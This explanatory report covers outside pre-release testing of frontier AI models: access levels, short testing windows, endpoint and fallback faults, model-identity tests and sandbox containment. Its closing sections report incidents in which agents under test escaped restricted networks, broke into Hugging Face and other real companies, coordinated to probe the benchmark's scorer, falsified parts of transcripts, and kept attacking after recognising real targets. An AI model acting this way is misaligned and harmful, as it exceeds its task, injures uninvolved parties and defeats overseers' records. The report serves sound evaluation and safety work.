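Deployment settings include the system prompt, the tools the model can use, and its text-generation settings. Without these, an evaluator may test a weaker system than customers will get, because the software around a model can greatly affect its performance. Descriptions of safeguards similarly help evaluators test refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes details of their safeguards' design, records of known weaknesses, and their classifiers' scores so that the institutes could target their attacks better.

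The developer's own test results are hardest to interpret when the developer shares only a summary. In one case OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was useful, because a contradiction would have been important, but METR could not see how thoroughly OpenAI had checked. Full transcripts would show whether a low internal score came from a weak model or a weak test. They may also contain details about pathogens or ways around the safeguards, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers redact what the evaluator does not need and share the rest only with evaluators that have strong security.

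### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three access levels:

- **AL1** covers black-box access with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and classifiers that the evaluator can switch on and off. The developer adds basic information, plus some detail on its safeguards, and allows at least 20 business days. This suits a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
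- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its tokens, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses, along with a detailed description of the developer's own tests. It is meant for a model that is much more capable than the last.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations, gradients and classifiers, a breakdown of the training data and complete internal reports, over more than 20 business days. It is meant for a model with a step change in ability, when the decision to release it depends on the results.

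Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the EU Code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, but they accept that the Code can be read in other ways. Apollo counts activations as part of the state of the art, while Charnock and colleagues leave them out of AL2. They inferred AL2 largely from the access companies had already given someone, whereas Apollo starts from what a test for deception requires. The European Commission could settle the question by issuing guidelines, as Apollo suggests.

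A single label can mislead, however. METR had a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw chain of thought, so its access to the model had the main features of AL1. But AL1 also requires 20 business days, and most evaluators get far less. Evaluators do better to state their access to the model, information and time separately, and Charnock and colleagues allow a developer to give different levels of each.

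### Leaks, reverse engineering and staff time

Developers' first worry is that deeper access could leak their secrets. Even log-probabilities can reveal a basic fact about a model's architecture. The model calculates its scores for all possible next tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out how long that list is. Activations and gradients reveal more, and could help someone recover some of the model's parameters. An evaluator who tests several companies' models might also unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another.

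A second danger is misuse. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it for an attack, or lose its credentials to someone who would. Records of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) are also valuable to criminals.

Charnock and colleagues mostly propose safeguards that are already common in other industries. The developer can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an API, so that the weights never leave its servers. It can issue accounts that expire, limit each person's access to what the task requires, record every action, and have evaluators read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Non-disclosure agreements cover what evaluators remember afterwards. More ambitious measures, such as secure enclaves (protected hardware for computing on a model without exposing it), still need to become more efficient. Apollo also proposes isolated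 testing environments but leaves the technical details to future research.

These measures address theft better than the shortage of staff time before a release, and they give staff logs to review and visitors to escort. A common standard would shorten negotiations, and a single liaison officer would reduce interruptions for engineers, but neither would eliminate the work. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already undergo outside assessments that no law requires. This shows that companies find their present arrangements worthwhile, but not that they would gain from giving evaluators access to gradients.

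Still, the case for AL2 is fairly strong. Companies have offered fine-tuning on custom data, sampling controls and log-probabilities before, so they know how to provide them. AL3 has greater security risks and less certain benefits on closed models, so it is more sensible to start AL3 with a few evaluators working on the developer's own premises. Zvi reports that OpenAI has agreed to do this with researchers from Goodfire.

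### OpenAI's practice, and review in place of testing

In November 2025 OpenAI described the access it gives outside assessors. By default they get models and information that it intends to make public. It provides deeper access, for example to helpful-only models, when it considers this necessary for an important safety question, and then requires stricter security. For GPT-5 it supplied early checkpoints and some of its own test results. Organisations testing the model's biology and hacking capabilities could compare it with and without safeguards, and several others could read its chain of thought directly. OpenAI also offered not to retain testers' data where needed.

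This was generous by the standards of the time. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they had given at least one outsider a helpful-only or base model. The deepest access Google DeepMind gave was to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off, and no company reported giving outsiders access to activations. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

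OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could fine-tune gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to reach the "High" level of danger in biology or cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework. It did this by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as possible. It judged that few organisations outside the major laboratories had the computing infrastructure and skill to do the same, so it asked outsiders to review the experiment instead of repeating it.

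Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of the model's test runs and details of the fine-tuning, and the reviewers recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some, which altered the final fine-tuning process, and published its reasons for rejecting others. Outside testers working in the last week before a release seldom have such a visible effect while changes are still possible.

A review of methods is weaker evidence than an independent test. Reviewers can notice that the developer used too little training data or an easy benchmark, but they are less likely to notice a fault in software they never ran or a result the developer left out. A review makes sense as a substitute only where outsiders cannot run the experiment, and developers could easily claim this too often. Outsiders could at least check the gpt-oss results later, because anyone with enough computing power could fine-tune the published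 weights and compare.

### Twenty days on paper

Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most detailed public list of actual testing windows. An AI model compiled it and a person spot-checked it, so anyone who needs an exact date should check the system cards it quotes. The table combines entries from this list with windows that evaluators and other researchers have reported.

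| Model | Evaluator | Time before release | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | 3 weeks of testing, begun 4 weeks before release | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and the UK institute | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | UK institute | 8 days | miclchen |
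| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | UK institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, including 6 weekdays | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | 4 business days, after an agreement for 5 | NPR |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | 15 weekdays from first access to final report | SecureBio |

None of these tests lasted 20 business days, and only METR's test of GPT-5 and SecureBio's of GPT-6.2 Astra came close. Evaluators do not always disclose their dates, so the table may not represent the whole field. Some companies claim longer windows: in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind reported that its longest continuous access was between three and five weeks, and xAI reported more than five. Neither company named the evaluator, so outsiders cannot check the claims. If xAI's claim is right, it contradicts Charnock and colleagues, who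 found no company that appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. In that time they have to free up staff, agree terms and connect their software to an unfamiliar endpoint. SecureBio disclosed that it had reduced the scope of its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, and it then received a day less time than agreed.

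Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected to need significant time to develop the right experiments, miclchen reports, citing the system card. Apollo had received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

Developers can reasonably reply that a model can change so much over four weeks that an evaluator who starts early may test something the company never releases. A short test can also find serious problems if the evaluator has its tasks ready. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its preliminary findings, including the missing refusals, on 30 October. Those five days were useful because the release was still more than two weeks away, which gave OpenAI time to fix the fault and SecureBio time to test the new variant. An evaluator that cannot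 get 20 days should therefore at least ask to test early enough for the developer to act on its findings.

### A five-day window in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly a short window fills up. Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks, makes 10 attempts at each, and uses 2 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model reads and writes:

100 tasks × 10 attempts × 2 million tokens = 2 billion tokens

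If the endpoint accepts 1 million tokens a minute, a run of 2 billion tokens takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's rates as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the run would cost $20,000 if all the tokens were input, or $28,000 if the model wrote a tenth of them. Some developers cover this cost with free credits.

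An evaluator that wants to compare the production version, the version without classifiers and the helpful-only version needs three runs of 33 hours each. Together they take about 100 hours and cost $60,000. That leaves about four of the 104 hours between 9 a.m. on Monday and 5 p.m. on Friday for reading transcripts and writing the report.

Now suppose the harness has a bug. The first run ends at about six on Tuesday evening. On Wednesday morning the team reads the transcripts and sees that the harness was cutting off a tool's output, so the model never received the results it needed. They fix the bug by five o'clock and start again. The second run ends at about two on Friday morning. The team then has one valid run of one version and one working day to interpret it.

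Replacing the checkpoint can disrupt testing even more. If the developer sends a new version at nine on Thursday morning, the team has 32 hours left for a full run that takes 33. It can halve the number of attempts, which increases the uncertainty due to variation between attempts by about 40%. Or it can report on the old checkpoint and say that it did not test the version the developer means to release.

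With long tasks, the token limit is no longer the main constraint. If each attempt lasts 12 hours and the evaluator has enough sandboxes to run 100 at once, the thousand attempts need ten rounds, or 120 hours. The week ends before they finish, even though they use less than a third of the permitted tokens per minute. Debugging also slows down, because a fault that appears eleven hours into an attempt takes another eleven hours to reproduce.

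Usage limits deserve as much attention in the negotiations as the number of days. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they give evaluators higher quotas than ordinary customers get but still cap requests per minute or tokens per day. A cap of 500 million tokens a day would make the 33-hour run take four days, whatever the per-minute limit.

The evaluator can reduce much of the risk before the window opens. It can run its whole test on a public model, which catches most faults in the harness, and then start on the new model with a pilot of ten tasks at one attempt each. With the figures above, the pilot uses 20 million tokens, costs $200 and takes as little as 20 minutes if the tasks are short. The evaluator should also decide beforehand which version to test first, in case there is no time for the others, and ask the developer to extend the window if it replaces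 a checkpoint. SecureBio had a week between receiving the updated variants of GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, which is longer than OpenAI had allowed it for all its testing of GPT-6 Astra.

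## Building the testbed and checking what the endpoint serves

The testbed is everything the evaluator builds around the model: the tasks, sandboxes, harness, connection to the endpoint, logs and scoring code. The evaluator can finish nearly all of it before the testing window opens. The endpoint is the exception because the developer runs it and can change it. Evaluators can easily mistake a fault in the endpoint for weak performance by the model.

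Few evaluators still write all this software themselves. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework for running and scoring tests of AI models. METR has built its own platform on top of it, and Apollo Research gave up its in-house framework after trying Inspect for three months, according to the institute. In June 2026 the institute published its Engineering Playbook, a guide that divides the infrastructure around Inspect into five layers. The Evaluate layer is the testing framework, and Isolate covers the sandboxes. Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can audit the calls and control their cost. Run gives researchers machines, data and computing power, and Scale is for hosting the largest open-weight models.

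### One run, step by step

In a simple hacking task, for example, an agent has to break into a server and read a secret string called a flag. The evaluator first writes a task file with the instructions for the model, the correct flag, the choice of harness, the scoring function, and limits on time and tokens.

When the run starts, Inspect creates the sandbox. For this task it might consist of two containers (isolated environments that share a physical machine), one with hacking tools for the agent and one with the vulnerable server. For security, AISI chose to have Inspect issue every command from outside the sandbox, so nothing inside it needs a connection to the endpoint. Some harnesses, such as a developer's own coding tool, run inside the sandbox instead, and Inspect relays their requests to the model.

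The harness first sends the endpoint the instructions, a description of the available tools, and settings such as how much effort the model should put into reasoning. The response contains a tool call, a structured request for an action such as scanning the server for open ports. The harness runs the scan in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back, since the model retains nothing between calls. This loop continues until the model submits a flag or reaches a limit.

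The Inspect framework logs the requests, responses and tool results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all settings, because the logs may be impossible to interpret without them.

The scorer comes last, and here it only has to compare two strings. But many tasks ask the agent to change something, and for those the scorer should check the change itself. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

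The connection has many chances to fail during a long run. If an agent makes 100 calls and each has a 0.5% chance of failing permanently, about 39% of runs will end early (1 − 0.995^100), however capable the model is. Harnesses therefore retry failed calls, but they can only retry failures they detect.

### How a faulty connection shows in the logs

| Fault | What the log shows | Effect on the score |
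|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Error responses, often in bursts when many runs are active | Lowers it if the harness runs out of retries and records a failure |
| Timeout | Requests that end without an answer after exactly the same wait | Lowers it most on hard tasks, where models reason longest |
| Cut-off answer | Text that stops mid-sentence, with many answers of the same length | Lowers it, again mostly on hard tasks |
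| Changed default setting | Far fewer reasoning tokens than expected, or equal scores at low and high effort | Lowers it wherever the task needs reasoning |
| Misread tool call | A command that appears as ordinary text while nothing runs in the sandbox | Makes a capable agent look incompetent |
| Safety classifier | A normal response with a refusal as the reason for stopping | Lowers it on dangerous topics |
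| Announced fallback | Another model's name in the response | Mixes the results of two models |
| Unannounced fallback | Nothing | Mixes them without the evaluator's knowledge |

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, documents several of these faults. Epoch ran popular open-weight models through different companies' endpoints on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It averaged four runs, retried each question up to three times after an error, and scored any remaining errors as wrong answers. Some endpoints returned rate-limit errors, and others sent empty or truncated answers before the model reached its token limit. A few answers exceeded the ten-minute timeout. The service that relayed requests to Amazon Bedrock did not pass on the reasoning setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium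 and high effort.

Scoring errors as wrong answers exaggerates the differences between providers, and Epoch AI did it only to show how much the choice of provider matters. For its public results, it normally makes sure that no errors remain, which is also the better rule for dangerous-capability tests. When a run times out or an answer is cut off, the evaluator should repeat the run with a higher limit rather than discard it. These errors are more common on hard tasks, so discarding the affected runs would remove hard tasks and inflate the score.

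Even when an endpoint works as documented, a model can score lower than it should if the evaluator calls it the wrong way. Many companies accept requests in the format of OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, which makes it easy to connect one harness to many models. Epoch AI cites a claim by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through MiniMax's own interface than through Chat Completions. An evaluator can easily check for a gap like this by running a few tasks through both interfaces.

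### What "with fallback" means

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "max with fallback". "Max" is the highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained "with fallback" in June, when it tested Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for dangerous topics, and when fallback is on, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer the requests they flag. "With fallback" presumably means the same for Opus 5.5, though the older model may be a different one.

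A score with fallback is therefore partly another model's score. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its overall index, mostly science questions. Counting refusals as failures instead of allowing fallback barely affects a broad average but can greatly change the result in a sensitive field. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports both kinds of score from the testing company Vals AI. Fable 5's overall score was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA-Diamond, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

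Neither GPQA figure measures Fable 5's scientific knowledge, because the higher one includes answers by Opus 4.8 and the lower one mostly reflects how often the classifiers intervened. Agents' Last Exam, a long-horizon agent test, found a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. This comparison is also confounded, because the classifiers determined which tasks fell into each group. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes a version without the classifiers, Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not release it to the public.

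Evaluators who have to use the filtered version can at least keep the two models separate. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier refusal arrives as a successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason, so software that counts only connection errors will miss it. By default, Inspect treats the refusal as ordinary output and the run usually scores zero, which AISI's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect has a setting that turns refusals into errors, but on its own it stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal. Evaluators can combine it with another setting that records the failed run and continues.

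With fallback on, the response includes the name of the model that produced it, and Inspect counts the switches in each run. After one switch in an agent's run, Anthropic's servers may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so the weaker model can end up doing most of a hacking task because of a single flagged command. The fallback model also has its own rate limit. When the evaluator exceeds it, the servers return the refusal, and the agent's score then depends on how many runs were active at the time.

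Logs don't help if the developer hides a switch to a weaker system. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their* that the 319-page system card for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, disclosed that the company would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. An outsider testing the public model's skill at AI research could have measured a weaker system without knowing it. Anthropic apologised within days and promised to make every such switch visible. Because a system card can disclose this practice, as this one did, evaluators should read it before they interpret results from a released model.

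### How much the infrastructure changes scores

The evaluator's own machines can also change a score. When Anthropic set up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands into a computer, its results didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing for reasons mostly unrelated to the model. Anthropic's servers killed any container that exceeded the recommended memory even for a moment, whereas the leaderboard's servers let containers go over briefly.

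Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, with the same model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points between strict enforcement and no limit (p < 0.01). Up to three times the recommended resources, the change in success was within the noise (p = 0.40), because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Between that level and no limit, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6.

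The additional resources let agents use methods that had been impossible before. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install a large set of standard data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The choice of limit therefore affects whether the test favours agents that use few resources or agents that make good use of many. A generous limit is usually right for testing dangerous abilities, since a real attacker can rent a larger machine.

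Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix faults in real software. Across 227 problems, each attempted ten times, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because endpoints respond more slowly when busy, though it did not measure this properly. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, but an outsider calling the endpoint usually has to share hardware with other users. Anthropic recommends running tests on several days, which is difficult in a five-day window.

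Chance alone produces differences of similar size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a checked subset of SWE-bench, with three models and two harnesses, for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The score for the same model and harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Anthropic advises scepticism about any gap below 3 points between agents unless both tests used the same documented set-up. That seems a sensible minimum, but it is probably too low for scores based on a single run.

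Differences between providers of the same open-weight model can be much larger. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison discussed an Artificial Analysis chart on which one model scored 93.3% through six providers, 80.0% through Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% through CompactifAI. The last score is weak evidence of connection faults, because CompactifAI specialises in compressing models and may well have served altered weights.

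A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) began to measure such gaps regularly. It runs a model's official weights on its own servers as a reference, then runs the same tests of tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents on the reference and each commercial endpoint. For the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest output limits scored no more than half as high as the reference on the science questions. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on the tool-use test, against 37% for the reference, because they handled tool calls differently. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference.

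The lowest-scoring endpoints for the first two models produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference. An evaluator can therefore easily monitor token counts as a warning sign from the first pilot run, without knowing any correct answers.

### Testing which model the endpoint serves

An endpoint can also serve the wrong model. The developer may have connected an old checkpoint by mistake, or a provider may have quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save money. Gao and colleagues proposed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

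The test needs a measure of how alike two texts are, called a kernel. A simple choice counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. The auditor then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two distributions:

MMD = average match within the reference answers + average match within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

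If both sets come from the same model, answers match about as well across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. A kernel that counted only identical answers could in principle detect any difference, but it would need far more samples because two long answers are rarely identical.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour in one word, and the auditor collects 100 answers from each source. The reference answers "red" 60 times and "blue" 40 times, and the endpoint answers "red" 80 times and "blue" 20 times. Two random reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two random endpoint answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and one random answer from each source matches with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The distance is 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

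To judge whether 0.08 is large, the auditor uses a permutation test. The auditor mixes all 200 answers, deals them at random into two new sets of 100, computes the distance again, and repeats this many times. If the source makes no difference, the real split should look like any random one. If 3 of 999 random splits give a distance of 0.08 or more, the p-value is (3 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.004, which is strong evidence that the sources differ. With only 20 answers from each source and the same proportions, about three splits in ten would reach 0.08, and the auditor could not tell whether the sources differ. In practice, auditors use many prompts and longer answers.

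*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test less reliable than this suggests. With answers of up to 50 tokens, the test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference) stayed below 0.2 when the endpoint served quantised versions of smaller models. It was usually close to 0.05, which is no better than guessing for an auditor who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms. The test also raised false alarms, because two honest deployments of the same model can give quite different answers if their serving software differs. A low p-value therefore shows that something has changed, but it may be only the serving software.

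*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues that uses more information from the trusted reference copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from the reference, then ranks the endpoint's answer among them using the reference model's probabilities. If both serve the same model, these ranks should be evenly spread. DiFR goes further by synchronising the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in sampling, so the auditor can check the endpoint's individual tokens against those the reference would produce. This check is more exact but requires a correctly configured copy of the model and an endpoint that exposes its seed, which not all providers offer.

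### What remains possible with a closed model

All these methods require a trusted copy, which an outside evaluator of an unreleased commercial model doesn't have. The developer could run the prompts on its stored checkpoint and hand over the answers, but then the reference would come from the party the evaluator is checking.

The evaluator can still compare the endpoint with itself by sending a fixed set of prompts on the first morning and repeating them every day. If the distance between Monday's and Thursday's answers is larger than random splits of the answers would produce, the evaluator should ask the developer what changed before combining the two days' results. With 20 prompts, 50 answers to each and 50 tokens per answer, one round takes 50,000 output tokens, which is negligible next to the 2 billion in a full test, though a model that reasons before answering will use several times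 more. An unchanged result shows only that the endpoint has been stable, which would also be true if the developer had connected the wrong checkpoint from the start.

After the release, the evaluator can make a second comparison by sending the same prompts to the public endpoint. If the answers match, the evaluator has some reason to believe its findings apply to the product. If they differ, the cause could just as easily be a new system prompt as further training.

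Both comparisons should include some sensitive prompts, because harmless prompts are unlikely to reveal a filter that acts only on dangerous ones. For example, the variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received, which differed only in their safeguards, would probably have answered questions about cooking in much the same way. The evaluator should count the refusals and take none of the prompts from its secret tasks. A developer that wanted to cheat could learn to recognise repeated prompts and send them to the right model, so the comparisons are better at catching mistakes, which are also more likely than cheating when the developer has agreed to the test.

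The most practical check on the first day is to run a public benchmark on which the developer has already scored the same checkpoint. The International Network recommends comparing early results with developers' reported scores and investigating large discrepancies. This catches truncated answers and lost reasoning settings, but not small differences. When Epoch AI changed the prompts and sampling settings for gpt-oss, the model's GPQA-Diamond scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and even that spread was not statistically significant.

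### Running open weights on the organiser's own servers

The organiser can avoid most of these doubts by using open weights, because it knows which file it downloaded. The US centre has tested Chinese open-weight models this way. The organiser can also read the model's full probabilities, so it can use the stronger identity tests to check commercial endpoints that serve the same model.

The organiser then has to serve the model correctly itself, which a developer would otherwise do. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes how the company served its first three reference models. It ran each one on eight powerful data-centre chips (Nvidia B200s), following the settings recommended by the model's developer and the makers of the serving software. It also published the software versions, numerical precision and launch settings. Two of the launch settings select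 the parsers that separate the model's reasoning and tool calls from the rest of its text. With the wrong parser, a model that calls its tools correctly can appear unable to use them.

The International Network considers degraded serving a particular risk for evaluators who host models themselves. Even a careful reference copy can score below the developer's endpoint, as Artificial Analysis's copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro did by a small margin. An organiser should therefore also run a few public tasks through the developer's endpoint and, if its own copy does worse, first look for a fault in its own setup.

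Testing a self-hosted model also shows only what anyone who downloads the weights can get from them. That is the right thing to measure for misuse, because such a person can leave out any filter the developer puts around its own service. The test doesn't show how the developer's app behaves with its system prompt and safeguards. An organiser that reports on both should test both and label the results separately.

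## Containing the agent during the test

A fault in the testbed usually spoils only a score, but when the agent's task is to break into computers, a fault can let it attack people who have nothing to do with the test. This happened several times in 2026, in tests involving a government institute, a security company and two developers.

### Why testing hacking ability is hazardous

To find out what an attacker could do with a model, an evaluator has to recreate some of the conditions of a real attack. The targets should resemble real company networks, and the agent may need internet access to download tools. The evaluator also asks the developer to switch off its cyber classifiers, because otherwise the test would partly measure the classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, open internet access and disabled classifiers have been common practice in frontier evaluations.

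Each of these choices removes a protection. On a realistic network, an agent cannot easily tell when it has moved from an invented company's systems to a real company's. An open connection lets it reach the real company, and without classifiers nothing interrupts it. The evaluator has also told the agent to attack something, so attacking a real company would roughly follow its instructions.

The same model is probably much safer in ordinary use. After its incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. Both companies were judging their own models with hindsight. If they are right, a test needs stricter containment than the finished product does.

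### The layers of containment

| Layer | What it does | What to check before the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Keeps the agent away from the organiser's other systems | The agent's code runs in its own virtual machine, with known flaws patched |
| Restricted network | Limits the addresses the agent can reach | An attempt to reach an outside address fails from every machine in the test, including the targets |
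| Simulated targets | Give the agent something to attack that belongs to nobody | No invented company shares a name or web address with a real one |
| Credentials | Limit what each run can open | Every run has its own, and they expire when it ends |
| Live monitoring | Alerts someone while the agent is still running | A staged breach sets off the alarm |
| Stop procedure | Ends the runs and cuts the connection | A named person on duty may use it without asking anyone, and has rehearsed it |

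For the first layer, a virtual machine is a stronger sandbox than a container because it has its own operating system kernel, while containers on the same machine share one.

The safest network setting is no connection, but many tasks need extra software. Organisers therefore often provide an internal store of software packages or a cache of web pages. The agent could escape through any such service, so each one needs as much protection as the sandbox.

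Several layers of containment help only if they fail independently. If two barriers each fail once in a hundred attempts and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in ten thousand attempts. But if both allow traffic to the same package store, one flaw in the store can defeat both.

### Three incidents compared

| Test | Who ran it | Internet access | How the organiser found out | Time from first attack to discovery |
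|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym benchmark | OpenAI | Blocked, but agents broke through | An alert about unusual account activity | 9 days (11 to 20 July) |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Anthropic, in an environment built by Irregular | Open by mistake | A search of old transcripts | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Two simulated networks | UK institute | Open on purpose | An alert about outgoing data | Up to 3 days (25 to 28 July) |

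### OpenAI's own test and Hugging Face

OpenAI conducted the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face without an outside organiser. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether agents can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch packages from a store inside OpenAI's research network. They found flaws in the store, reached the internet through it, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

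OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, and some took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so organisers should keep a second record, such as network logs, where the agent cannot tamper with it.

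OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the package store crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

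To stop a model quickly, an organiser needs a complete list of where it is running. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July, when staff investigating a separate alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used a model from the research model's family. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint.

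The account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover the events in May or the company's response. The account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more credible.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own past runs for agents that had reached the internet. It began on 23 July and halted all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in environments supplied by Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models behaved:

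- **Claude Opus 4.7** had to attack an invented company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself into thinking it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026.
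- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic had told all three models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. The company blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says instead that the environments had internet access for realism, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. In either case, checking the connection from inside the environment would have shown that the prompt was wrong.

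The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. Anthropic was also unlikely to find the incidents by reading a sample of its transcripts, because only six of 141,006 runs were affected and a random sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of containing at least one of them. An automatic alert for any outside connection would have been far more effective. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

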